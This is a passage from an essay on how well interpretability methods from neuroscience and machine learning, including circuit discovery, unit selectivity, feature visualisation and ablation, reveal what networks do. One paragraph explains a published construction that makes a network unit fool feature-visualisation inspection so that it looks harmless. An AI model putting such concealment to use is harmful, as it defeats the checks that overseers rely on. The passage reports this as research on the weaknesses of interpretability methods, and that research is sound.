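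A brain can change its behaviour only by gradually changing how its neurons connect and fire, and it has to keep working while it changes. The essay says that learning "does not refactor", meaning that it does not reorganise a system while leaving its behaviour the same. Gradient descent also works gradually, adjusting each weight according to the whole network's performance. The essay suggests that this kind of adjustment ties a system's parts more closely to its surroundings and behaviour, and that this is why methods based on tuning and stimulation seem to work better on brains and trained networks than on chips.

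The chip also runs stored programs. Its wiring is the same for all three games, and everything specific to Donkey Kong is in the game's code, which the lesions didn't touch. In a brain or an image classifier, what the system has learned is stored in its connections. A language model is somewhere in between, because it uses the same weights for very different tasks depending on the prompt.

As evidence, the essay cites successes in neuroscience that no one would expect from the chip study. Researchers have found human neurons that respond to pictures of Jennifer Aniston, decoded where an animal is about to go, and erased particular memories. The Jennifer Aniston neurons are weak evidence because they are a tuning result, and tuning results were misleading on the chip. Erasing a memory is much better evidence because the researchers had to identify the right cells and then predict what would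 happen without them.

The essay presents its explanation as a guess. Gradual training can't be enough to make a system easy to interpret, because gradient descent adjusted the skull-drawing network gradually and as a whole, and most of its units still looked like noise.

Jonas and Kording expected this sort of objection. They agree that brains differ greatly from processors and that generalising from one to the other requires care. But many of the differences should have made the chip easier to study, because it is small and deterministic, has only one type of transistor and is open to any experiment. Brains, like chips, have parts that switch their inputs and outputs, and they have oscillations that may act as clocks. Jonas and Kording therefore see "little reason to assume" that the methods are more meaningful on brains.

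This reply puts the burden of proof on the methods' defenders, which seems right, but it isn't evidence that the methods fail on brains. The chip study shows that results that look just like those in neuroscience can come from a system where the usual interpretation would be wrong, but not how often that happens in a brain.

### Judging a method by its predictions

Lindsay thinks trained artificial networks are a better test of the methods than a chip, because they have more in common with brains. If someone suspects that a method works on brains only because brains learn by local rules, researchers can train networks with such rules and see whether the method works better on them.

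Nobody knows in advance how a trained network works, which is a drawback when testing methods on one. Lindsay considers this an advantage, because researchers who know the answer may let it guide their analysis and then credit the method with finding it. Tests on tidy systems also favour methods that find the simple mechanisms people already have in mind, but the real mechanism may be one that nobody has thought of.

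She proposes to judge a method by whether it leads to an insight that further experiments confirm, and distinguishes four levels of success:

1. The analysis gives no result, or one that nobody can interpret.
2. The result offers some intuition but is too vague to act on.
3. The result is clear enough to suggest a new experiment.
4. The experiment confirms the insight.

Her example is a network that classifies handwritten digits with various kinds of visual noise added. The method is demixed principal component analysis, which is meant to separate the activity into components that each depend on one thing, such as the digit or the kind of noise. If every component depends on both, the method stays at the first level. If the components separate cleanly, removing the noise components from the activity should make the network better at recognising digits. If that prediction holds, the method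 reaches the top level.

Lindsay wants researchers to try many methods on many networks, choose the combinations in advance and publish every result. Otherwise people would hear only about the analyses that worked. Researchers have already done some of this testing, especially on the selectivity of single units. Lindsay and David Bau, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, argued for such testing again in *Testing Methods of Neural Systems Understanding* (2023). She has since proposed that the two fields merge. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, quotes her as saying "it's neuroscience that would benefit the most".

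A wrong explanation can still produce a correct prediction. Suppose a researcher concludes from the lesions that a certain transistor is the Donkey Kong transistor and predicts that Donkey Kong will fail on a second chip with the same lesion. The prediction would be correct, so the false insight would reach the fourth level. A better experiment would run an unrelated program that uses the same part of the adder on the lesioned chip. The researcher would expect the program to work, but it would fail. A confirmed prediction is therefore more valuable when other plausible explanations predict a different result, and it takes some imagination to think of those explanations.

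### Building a network around a known answer

Another option is to test the methods on an artificial network built with a known mechanism. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) describes a compiler that turns short, readable programs into transformer weights.

One of their programs computes, at each position in a string of letters, what fraction of the letters so far are x. For the string "xacx", the steps are:

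| Letter | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it x? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The compiler turns the first step into a layer of ordinary units, which handles each position separately. The second step has to combine positions, so the compiler turns it into an attention layer. Each variable gets its own place in the activations. Researchers therefore know where "is it x?" is stored and what uses it, and can check whether a method such as probing or ablation identifies the right location.

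However, compiled networks differ from trained ones in that most of their weights and activations are zero and they have no superposition. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the activations into fewer dimensions. This reduced the letter-counting network from 14 dimensions to 6, and it worked about as well as before.

A network that sorts numbers also stayed almost perfectly accurate after compression, but its layers' outputs no longer matched the original's. The compiled version had used a separate dimension for each position that a number could move to, whereas the compressed version seemed to store the position as a single quantity. Even this limited use of gradient descent had changed the mechanism, so the original program was no longer a reliable standard for checking a method's findings.

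*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by training a new network and forcing it to keep the mechanism. Suppose the program adds two numbers and then doubles the sum. Given 1 and 2, it computes 3 and then 6. Given 4 and 5, it first computes 9. Replacing the 3 in the first calculation with that 9 should change the output to 18. The researchers choose a part of the network to hold the sum, make the same swap in that part's activations, and train the network until it also outputs 18.

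This alone isn't enough, because other parts of the network might also affect the answer. Gupta and colleagues therefore swap the activations of the unused parts too, and penalise any change in the output. They used this method to make 86 small transformers, whose weights are distributed much like those of normally trained ones. When they set activations to zero instead of swapping them, some of the supposedly unused parts did affect the output. This may be a bad test, but they concede that the known circuits may not be entirely accurate.

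### How well do circuit-finding methods do?

Several methods automate circuit analysis by searching for the connections that produce a behaviour. ACDC tests each connection by removing it, and keeps those whose removal changes the output. Edge attribution patching (EAP) is faster because it uses gradients to estimate each connection's effect. EAP-IG makes these estimates more accurate by averaging the gradients over several points between two inputs.

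On InterpBench's 16 main networks, Gupta and colleagues found that ACDC and EAP-IG did best and plain EAP did poorly. They suspect that the networks' special training had made the gradients very small. If so, plain EAP might do better on ordinary networks.

Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared results on a network with a known circuit and on real language models. The task was to complete sentences such as "Ann and Tom were at the park, and Tom gave a ball to", where the answer is Ann. These are some of the results:

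| Method | Known circuit: score for finding the right connections (1 is best) | GPT-2: distance from the full model's behaviour (0 is best) |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Measuring each connection's effect exactly | 0.28 | 0.02 |
| EAP, replacing signals with those from another input | 0.73 | 0.03 |
| EAP, replacing signals with their averages | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| EAP-IG, applied to activations | 0.81 | 0.03 |

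The first score is the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit above one from outside it, so guessing should give about 0.5. The second measures the gap between how strongly the full model favours the right answer and how strongly circuits of various sizes do.

The methods rank very differently in the two columns. Exact measurement did worse than chance on the known circuit but had the best score on GPT-2. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they ran it on too few examples, because it is slow, and that measuring connections one at a time may not predict what happens when many are missing. Averages gave the second-best result on the known circuit and a much worse one on GPT-2. Small differences in the first column mean little because the comparison includes only one known circuit, but these differences are large.

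So either a method that reproduces a model's behaviour well may still be poor at finding the mechanism, or the constructed network is a poor guide to real ones, and these results can't distinguish the two. Later work hasn't helped much, because the newest methods often lack a score on the known circuit. In a 2025 competition based on the same benchmark, three teams entered eight methods and improved on earlier results for real models. However, the results table in Arad, Belinkov and colleagues (2025), *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, has no known-circuit score for any of the entries it lists.

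Newer results on InterpBench itself are fairly good. In *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026) counted how many connections would have to change to turn the circuit a method found into the true one. Over 17 tasks, the average was 2.98 for EAP-IG and 3.61 for EAP. Between 72% and 81% of the errors were missed connections, so the connections these methods report are more trustworthy than their omissions.

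Yin and colleagues' own method, CircuitLasso, averaged 3.16 without any interventions. It records activations and uses regression to predict later parts of the network from earlier ones, rather like Granger causality, which did much worse on the chip. CircuitLasso has the advantage that the order of the layers is known, so it never has to work out which of two parts influences the other. Neuroscientists usually do, because brain areas tend to connect in both directions.

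Researchers also worked out by hand a circuit in GPT-2 for the language-model task above. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that different combinations of search method and score find different parts of this circuit, and none finds all of it.

### When the true circuit gets the lower score

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers usually judge a candidate circuit by its faithfulness. They replace every signal from outside the circuit, for example with signals from another input, and check how closely the output matches the full model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the higher-scoring of two circuits of the same size is also the better one. They counted a circuit as better if it gave the full model's answer more often on new inputs.

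The tests used ten InterpBench networks and four tasks in ordinary language models. When two circuits found by automatic methods were compared, the worse one got the higher faithfulness score in 8.7% of pairs in the InterpBench networks and 18% in the language models. Many of these mistakes hardly matter. In the InterpBench pairs, the two circuits typically differed by less than half a percentage point in how often they matched the full model.

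For one InterpBench network, Geng and colleagues compared the known circuit with altered versions of it. When they replaced signals from outside the circuit with zeros, the worse circuit got the higher score in 72% of the comparisons, and it matched the full model's answers 61 percentage points less often on average.

They think this happens because replacing the outside signals also changes the circuit's inputs, so a circuit can score well by handling the replacements well. To test this, they restored some of the original signals for 100 wrongly ranked pairs of circuits. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that, when restored, ranked the better circuit first, including on new inputs. Some success was likely because they tried up to 50 sets for each pair, but in 60 cases restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough.

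Their definition of a better circuit also has limits. On all ten InterpBench networks, the circuits from EAP-IG matched the full model's answers at least as often, on average, as the known circuit did. In one case they matched 100% of the time, compared with 97.8% for the known circuit. Geng and colleagues had included every outgoing connection from each part of the known circuit, and some of these may be useless, which would give other circuits of the same size an advantage. Even so, these results mean that perfect agreement with a model's behaviour doesn't identify its mechanism. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding circuits, reports several measures separately because they often disagree.

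### What each kind of test can show

The last kind of test is comparison with a random baseline, such as Mueller and colleagues' random circuits or the untrained networks in the comparisons with V1. Random baselines are also a standard check on sparse autoencoders.

| Test | What researchers know in advance | What a failure shows | What a success leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineered system, such as the 6502 | How it works at every level | The inference is unsafe for at least some systems | Whether the method works on systems that learn |
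| Constructed network, such as those in InterpBench | Which mechanism the researchers put in | The method can miss a mechanism even in a small network | Whether it works on large networks that do many tasks |
| Confirmed prediction | Nothing about the mechanism | The insight, or the prediction drawn from it, was wrong | Whether another explanation predicts the same thing |
| Random baseline | That nothing was learned | The result doesn't depend on learning | Whether the interpretation is right |

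Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled networks a "minimum bar". Gupta and colleagues similarly say that methods which fail on InterpBench won't give faithful results on the most advanced language models. Their claim is too strong if plain EAP failed because of unusually small gradients. The objection to the chip applies here too, since people understand these networks only because someone designed them, and a method may fail because of that design.

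It helps to find out why a method failed. Jonas and Kording could trace the misleading lesion results to parts that several games share, and trained networks and brains can also use the same parts for several tasks. If small gradients are the problem, researchers can measure the gradients in an ordinary network to see whether that explanation applies.

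## Does a unit's response to stimuli show what the unit does?

Some of the microprocessor's transistors were strongly tuned to the brightness of a pixel but had no direct part in setting it. This is a problem for neuroscientists, because tuning is one of the oldest ways they infer what a cell does. For example, Hubel and Wiesel's cells fire most for a bar at one angle and less as the bar turns away from it, so it is natural to call them edge detectors. Lindsay lists single-cell selectivity among the tools that experiments on artificial networks have already called into question.

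### How selective is a unit?

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, adapted an index from visual neuroscience. They averaged a unit's activation over the images in each class and compared the highest of these averages with the average for all other classes:

selectivity = (highest − others) / (highest + others)

Suppose a unit has an average activation of 6 for waterfalls and 2 for everything else. Its selectivity is (6 − 2) / (6 + 2) = 0.5. A unit that is active only for waterfalls scores 1, and one with the same average for every class scores 0.

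The index undervalues some informative units. In a network with ten classes, a unit might average 4 for five of them and 0 for the other five. Its activation would rule out half the classes every time, yet the unit would score only 0.38. Morcos and colleagues therefore repeated their analyses with mutual information, which measures information about any class, and got similar results.

Other studies use other indices. *Psychological Concept Neurons* (2026) scores a language model's units by how well their activations rank sentences about a certain concept above other sentences. The choice of index can determine what kind of tuning researchers find. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) searched 17 language models for units tuned to numbers. When they ranked units by how well a straight line fitted the responses, the activations of the top units all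 rose or fell steadily with the number. With a curved fit, they also found units in every model that responded most strongly to a number in the middle of the range.

High selectivity can also arise by chance, because a large model has so many units that some will fit almost any concept. Wu and colleagues picked the most selective units using one set of sentences and tested them on another. In a representative model, the gap between a unit's responses to the concept and to other text fell from about 6 times the spread of the responses to about 2 times on the second set. For several concepts, the remaining selectivity was lower than for made-up concepts.

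Mohan, Naganoor and colleagues (2026) guard against this in *IRIS*, a study of how vision transformers respond to striped patterns. They measure each unit's preference for an angle at five stripe widths and keep the best result. They then shuffle the angles many times, again keeping the best of the five results for each shuffle, and count a unit as tuned only if at most about 5% of the shuffles match or beat its result. Many units pass, especially in early and middle layers. Their tuning is real, but the network may not use it, just as the two-pixel network didn't use unit B.

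### What happens without the selective units?

Morcos and colleagues switched off units one at a time in three image classifiers. If selective units were the most important, removing them should have harmed performance the most. In a small network that recognised handwritten digits, the correlation between a unit's selectivity and the harm from removing it was 0.095. In a larger network trained on small photographs it was −0.428, so less selective units tended to matter more. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, perhaps because they detect edges and textures that are useful for every class. In the later layers, selectivity and harm were unrelated. They warned that studying highly selective units, or searching for the input that activates a unit most, could be misleading.

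However, they had measured damage to the network's overall performance, and a waterfall detector should matter mainly for recognizing waterfalls. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) measured the damage to each class separately. One network in the study sorted photographs into 365 kinds of place and had a unit that responded to beds. Removing this unit reduced overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and 15 for bedrooms. With 365 classes, a 23-point loss in one lowers the average by only 0.06 points.

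For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points. The largest drop among 365 classes will look bad whether or not the unit is specialised, so Zhou and colleagues also removed random mixtures of units. This lowered accuracy on the worst-affected class by less, which suggests that the individual units were specialised. A simple classifier given a unit's selectivity for every class correctly predicted the worst-affected class 38% of the time, compared with less than 1% by chance.

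These results are compatible with those of Morcos and colleagues, but they limit what we can conclude from that study. A unit's selectivity predicts fairly well which class the unit helps with, but only weakly how much it helps. Barrett and colleagues, two of whom had worked on the earlier study, described the correlation between selectivity and damage to the worst-hit class as significant but weak. Its magnitude was about 0.22, which leaves about 95% of the variation in damage unexplained.

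Removing units has a limitation of its own, since it only tests a network that learned with those units in place. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, instead changed how much selectivity a network learned in the first place. During training, they minimised:

classification error − α × average selectivity

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. In a network trained on 200 classes of small photographs, a moderate penalty lowered average selectivity from 0.35 to 0.22 and raised accuracy from 51.6% to 53.6%. Even at a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was no worse than with ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity always lowered accuracy, to about 25% when the reward was strong.

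Training could have lowered the penalty by spreading each selective response over several units. Leavitt and Morcos therefore searched for the most selective weighted sums of units, and found that the penalty had reduced selectivity in those sums too.

So image classifiers don't need very selective units, but an ordinary network may still rely on the ones it has. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) suggests that class selectivity in single neurons may be a red herring. That is a reasonable warning about the index, but too strong a claim about tuning in general. A unit that detects wheels may be important to a network and still have low class selectivity, because cars, buses and bicycles all have wheels. Leavitt and Morcos themselves cite a 2018 study of image networks in which removing units tuned to particular angles did more damage than removing other units.

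### Selective units in language models

More recent work on language models also finds that responses are informative but unreliable. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) tested seven models on 67 grammatical phenomena. For each phenomenon, the researchers removed the 1% of units that responded to it most. Accuracy fell by 7.61% on average, compared with 1.68% when they removed random units. In DeepSeek, the effect was only 0.76%.

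Wu and colleagues got different results from two ways of finding the units that a model uses for Chinese or English. One ranks units by how strongly they respond to a language, and the other by an estimate of how much changing them would affect the model's predictions in that language. With the first ranking, which they tried on nine models, removing the units for a language hurt that language more than the other in seven models for Chinese and seven for English. With the second, removing the "Chinese" units hurt Chinese more in all 17 models tested, but removing the "English" units clearly hurt English more in only five.

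Removing units selected by their estimated effect can impair one domain much more than others. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the units chosen for one language task disrupted other language tasks by 20.4% and tasks in other domains by less than 0.5%. The models could still reason but made grammatical mistakes.

A single unit is often too small a part to study, though. Wu and colleagues took the unit most selective for a concept, such as Paris, and held its activation at a fixed value. This made the model's output worse without bringing up the concept, whereas pushing activity along a direction spread over many units did bring it up. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) ranked units by their importance to a model's reasoning, once on each half of the data. The two rankings had a correlation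 of only 0.059, compared with 0.37 for groups of 30 units and 0.78 for groups of 100. A unit's tuning can't predict its importance if that importance changes with the choice of data.

Narrower behaviours can depend on far fewer units. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) describes groups of seven to nine units that tested as both necessary and sufficient for a behaviour on sampled prompts. One group of nine, spread over seven layers, handles the plural ending -s, and another group handles the choice between "there is" and "there are". Reasoning draws on many abilities, so it isn't surprising that no single unit has a stable effect on it.

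### Three features in two units

A network may have more features to represent than it has units, which is one reason to look beyond single units. Suppose a layer with two units has to represent three features: fur, wheels and water. It can give each feature its own direction, 120 degrees from the other two. To read a feature, a later unit multiplies the two activations by the coordinates of that feature's direction, adds the products and sets a negative sum to zero.

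| What is in the picture | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Fur reading | Wheels reading | Water reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fur | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Wheels | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Water | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fur and wheels | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, every reading is right. When two are present, the readings are too low, and when all three are present, they cancel. This arrangement is called superposition, and it works well if features are rare. If each feature appears independently in 1% of pictures, two or more appear together in only about 0.03%, but if each appears in half the pictures, two or more appear together half the time.

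A tuning study of unit 2 would correctly find that it responds most to wheels. But removing the unit would hurt the recognition of both wheels and water, because the two would then produce the same activity in unit 1. The tuning study would therefore miss half of the unit's function. The three features are easy to find as directions, and researchers developed sparse autoencoders to look for such directions in real networks.

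Brains may have the same problem. According to Barrett and colleagues, neurons with clear tuning are relatively uncommon, and neurons with ambiguous tuning often carry a lot of information about the task, especially when researchers analyse them together.

### When should features line up with units?

As the algebra with Q showed, researchers have no reason to expect single units in a purely linear network to mean anything. The same applies to the individual coordinates of a transformer's residual stream (the running total to which every layer adds its output), which have no special status.

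A nonlinear function such as ReLU acts on each unit separately, so mixing the units beforehand changes the result. Interpretability researchers call this a privileged basis, meaning that the architecture encourages features to line up with individual units. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how much this matters when the language model Llama 3.1 8B chooses the right verb form, such as "are" after "The parents". They looked for circuits among the activations of units just after the nonlinear function, and among the outputs of the same layers, where the outgoing weights have already mixed those activations. The circuits built from activations were about 100 times smaller. With a better way of estimating each unit's effect, they found circuits of around 200 units that reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly and were as compact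 as circuits built from sparse autoencoder features.

Single units had a poor reputation partly because earlier studies had often measured the mixed outputs instead and treated those as "neurons". But a circuit of 200 units is still a population, and a unit can be useful in it without having a simple meaning.

Neurons' limited energy and inability to fire at negative rates may provide a stronger push towards one feature per neuron. Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022), in *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, explain why. Take two independent quantities that each vary evenly between −1 and 1, such as an animal's position from left to right and from front to back. If each neuron represents one quantity, it needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going below zero. Now suppose that the neurons mix the quantities:

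- neuron 1 = 0.8 × first − 0.6 × second + baseline
- neuron 2 = 0.6 × first + 0.8 × second + baseline

The lowest value of each mixture is −0.8 − 0.6 = −1.4, so the baseline has to be 1.4. If energy is the average squared activity, the separate neurons use 2.67 in total and the mixed ones 4.59, although both pairs carry the same information. If activity could be negative, neither pair would need a baseline, and each pair would use 0.67. The preference for separate neurons therefore requires both constraints.

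Whittington and colleagues prove this for linear representations of independent quantities. They later corrected a more general theorem, which fails without extra assumptions. In simulations, nonlinear networks with these constraints also learned to separate the quantities, at least in their later layers. Making activity sparse did not have the same effect.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (2024) shows that whether neurons separate two quantities depends on whether the extreme values of one can occur together with the extreme values of the other, not on whether the quantities are independent. If an animal visits only a diamond-shaped area in the middle of a room and never the corners, equal mixtures of the two position coordinates need a baseline of only 0.71, while separate neurons still need 1, so mixing is more efficient. A neuroscientist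 could therefore find clean tuning in one environment and mixed tuning in another, even if the brain follows the same principle in both.

Features in artificial networks line up with units to some extent. One would expect them to do so less neatly than the theory predicts for brains, because standard training doesn't usually penalize activity, though many networks have ReLU units and weight decay is common. Meenakshi Khosla, Alex Williams and colleagues compared tuning across brains and across networks trained on images or sounds (*Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, 2024). If the choice of axes were arbitrary, mixing one system's units at random wouldn't make them harder to match with another's. In both brains and networks, some axes were consistently favoured, and the networks' axes partly matched those of the brain. This is evidence against the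 idea that tuning curves are meaningful only in brains.

Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) offer a way to guess which units are worth interpreting in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They look for "Rosetta neurons", pairs of units in independently trained models that respond most similarly to the same inputs. The number of Rosetta neurons grows roughly as the 0.5th to 0.7th power of the total number of units. With an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many units has about four times as many Rosetta neurons, so they make up a smaller share of the model. Untrained networks had few matches and no such trend.

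In larger models, the shared units were more selective, while the rest still had mixed responses. One shared unit picked out JavaScript from code in several languages with an F1 score of 0.98 (1 is best). Another unit that responded to JavaScript, but had no counterpart in the other model, scored only 0.09. This was a single hand-picked comparison, and a unit can detect JavaScript without the model depending on it. But removing the shared units as a group sharply reduced performance.

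### Grid cells in networks that navigate

Grid cells are a striking example of tuning in the brain. As a rat explores a room, each grid cell fires at many places, regularly spaced in a triangular grid. In 2018, two teams, one of them at DeepMind, reported that artificial networks developed grid-like units when they learned path integration, the task of tracking their position from their own movements. The result suggested that grid cells are a natural solution to this task, which both brains and gradient descent had found.

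Rylan Schaeffer, Mikail Khona and Ila Fiete disputed this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks with different settings. Most learned to track position, but only about a tenth of those had grid-like units. Whether grids appeared depended heavily on how researchers encoded the position the network had to report. In the networks that developed grids, the target was a set of simulated place cells (cells that fire at one location), each with a ring of inhibition around its centre and a carefully chosen width. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that researchers had in effect built in the grids.

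Ben Sorscher, Surya Ganguli and others who had worked on one of the earlier models replied in *When and why grid cells appear or do not appear in trained path integrators* (2022). Their published theory already specified which targets and constraints should produce triangular grids, and they said grids appeared reliably when the theory predicted them, and only then. In their view, many of the 11,000 networks had failed as expected. Schaeffer and colleagues answered that the theory was only a rough guide, and that the reply had confirmed their main point, since the conditions for producing grids had little to do with path integration.

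The two sides disagree more about how to interpret the simulations than about the simulations themselves. Both accept that grid-like tuning appears under some conditions and not others, and a theory that predicts those conditions is a real achievement. But the original inference, that grid-like tuning shows what the units are for, looks weak because thousands of networks tracked their position without such tuning. The conditions would support a claim about brains only with independent evidence that brains meet them.

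Other kinds of spatial tuning are even easier to get. Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love showed views of a virtual room to networks built for object recognition, and found many units that resembled place cells, border cells and head-direction cells (*The inevitability and superfluousness of cell types in spatial cognition*, 2024). Untrained networks had them too. The researchers could still decode location from the other units alone.

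### Can a picture of the preferred input mislead?

Some evidence suggests that the images generated by feature visualisation reveal something real about a unit. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (Lindsay, 2020) describes experiments in which researchers generated such images for biological visual neurons. The images looked unnatural, yet they drove the neurons beyond their normal firing rates.

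An image that excites a unit may still be a poor guide to what the unit does with ordinary pictures. Robert Geirhos, Been Kim and colleagues demonstrated this by building networks that fool the method (*Don't trust your eyes*, 2023). Their trick exploits the fact that generated images look very different from photographs, so a network can learn to tell them apart. In simplified form, the altered unit computes:

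activation = ReLU(original − K × s) + ReLU(decoy − K × (1 − s))

Here s is 0 for a photograph and 1 for a generated image, and K is larger than either signal ever gets. For photographs, the second term is zero and the unit behaves as before. For generated images, the first term is zero, so the procedure produces whatever picture most strongly activates the decoy. A dishonest developer could use this to make a unit look harmless to anyone who checks it with feature visualisation.

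Geirhos and colleagues also found a milder version of this problem in unaltered networks. Through much of the network, a generated image caused very different activity from photographs that excited the same unit. The two kinds of input can therefore produce the same activation through different intermediate activity. They also proved that, without strong assumptions about the network, knowing which inputs excite a unit most reveals very little about its response to other inputs. The proof applies to neurons as well, because the stimulus that excites a cell most is only one point on its tuning curve.

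Real photographs may be more useful than generated images. In a 2021 experiment by Judy Borowski and colleagues, people judged which of two photographs would excite a unit more. They were right 92% of the time after seeing photographs that strongly or weakly excited the unit, and 82% of the time after seeing generated images. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so the generated images helped too. Researchers can check a generated image against photographs that excite the same unit. If both also produce similar activity in the layers before the unit, the generated image is less likely to be misleading.

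## Does removing parts of a network show what those parts do?

In 1861 the surgeon Paul Broca examined the brain of a man who had lost nearly all his speech and found damage in the left frontal lobe. Thirteen years later Carl Wernicke described patients with damage further back, who spoke fluently but made little sense. Such losses of language, called aphasias, have for over a century been a main source of evidence about which parts of the brain language depends on. A lesion tests what depends on a unit, which a tuning curve can't do because it shows only what makes the unit respond. Researchers have recently begun to damage parts of language models to produce artificial aphasias.

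### What a lesion can show

If damage to one part of a system impairs a task, the system as it was then needed that part for the task. This shows little about what the part does. Suppose damage to area X impairs arithmetic but not reading. Arithmetic may be harder, so that any damage would affect it first. Neuropsychologists look for a double dissociation, in which damage to X impairs arithmetic but not reading and damage to Y impairs reading but not arithmetic, because a difference in difficulty can't explain both results.

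Even a double dissociation doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. Roll, Kries and colleagues (2026) recall in *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* that David Plaut and Tim Shallice produced one in 1993 by damaging a small network without such modules. The microprocessor is another example, since some lesions stopped only one game although no transistor was specific to a game.

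Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025) point out in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* that a lesion can also ruin a task without removing everything the task needs. They therefore add a faithfulness test, which disables everything outside the candidate circuit.

### Three ways to remove a unit

A stroke destroys tissue, but a researcher who removes a unit from an artificial network has to choose a number to replace its activation. The usual choices are zero, the unit's average activation over many inputs, and its activation on one other input. The last of these is called activation patching.

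Suppose a network chooses between "is" and "are". Unit U has an activation of 6 after a plural subject such as "The keys" and 4 after a singular one such as "The key". Unit C has an activation of 10 whatever the subject. The output is U + C − 15, and a positive output means "are". For "The keys", the three kinds of ablation give these outputs:

| Replacement value | Output after ablating U | Output after ablating C |
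|---|---|---|
| None (intact network) | 1 | 1 |
| Zero | −5 | −9 |
| Average | 0 | 1 |
| Value from "The key" | −1 | 1 |

Zero ablation makes C look more important than U, but C makes no difference under the other two methods. Both results are right in a sense. The network would fail without C, because the −15 works only if C is present, but C carries no information about whether the subject is plural. By pointing to C, zero ablation would mislead a researcher who wants to know where the network represents plurals.

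Hanna and colleagues consider zero the worst replacement value for language models, whose activations are seldom zero. The later layers then receive a value they never received in training, which may cause the damage, rather than the loss of anything the unit represents. Averages are less extreme, but they can also be values that don't occur in normal operation, as 5 is for U. Patching uses a value that does occur, though perhaps never together with the network's other current activations. The result of patching also depends on the second input. A value from "The dogs" would leave the output at 1, and U would look useless.

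Brains have this problem too, but in a different form. Most cortical neurons are silent at any given moment, so silence is more normal for a neuron than an output of zero is for many units in a language model. But a stroke kills many neighbouring cells at once and cuts off their signals to other areas. Neurologists call the resulting loss of function in distant, undamaged regions diaschisis. Within one forward pass of a language model, a disturbance can only travel to later layers, which makes it easier to trace.

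### Finding a language network with a brain scanner's test

Neuroscientists find a person's language areas by scanning their brain while showing them sentences and lists of made-up words, then picking out the places that respond more to the sentences. People with damage confined to these areas have trouble with language but can still largely do arithmetic, reason and work out what others are thinking.

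AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, ran this test on language models. They gave each model 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words, and recorded the output of every transformer block. For each unit they calculated a t-value, the difference between its average responses to the two kinds of text divided by the uncertainty in that difference. They called the units with the highest t-values the model's "language network".

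They then ablated these units in ten models and measured performance on three collections of language tests. Removing the top 0.125% of units lowered performance across the models by 0.8 standard deviations, which is conventionally considered a large effect. In a model the size of Llama 3 8B, that is about 160 of 131,072 units. Removing the same number of random units, drawn three times per model, lowered performance by 0.1 standard deviations. Mistral 7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool" after losing the top 1%, but with "jumps over the lazy dog" after losing random units.

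The selected units also responded less to equations and computer code than to sentences, as the brain's language areas do. Removing them hurt the models' judgments of whether a sentence is acceptable much more than their performance on some tests of whether one sentence follows from another. The method was less successful outside language. AlKhamissi and colleagues also selected units using neuroscientists' tests for demanding reasoning and for thinking about other minds. Those units mattered more than random ones in only three of the ten models for reasoning and four for thinking about other minds.

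Hanna and colleagues doubt that the language units are a language network. Some units in language models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and storing those activations imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. If the test picks out these outliers, setting them to zero would destroy all the model's abilities, including language.

This is a serious objection, but the use of t-values weakens it. Multiplying all of a unit's activations by 20 leaves its t-value unchanged, so an outlier would be selected only if it also distinguished sentences from non-words more reliably than most units do. The comparison with random units can't show whether the objection is right, because a random set contains few outliers. A better control would be random units with equally large activations.

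The choice of control is a wider problem with this method. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) reports that in 20 models, units selected for reasoning about other minds generally also mattered for pragmatic tasks, which require working out what a speaker means beyond the literal words. It compared these units with the least active ones. If the least active units are already close to zero, setting them to zero barely disturbs the model, and almost any other units would seem important by comparison. *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), which covers 16 models, uses both random and least active units as controls.

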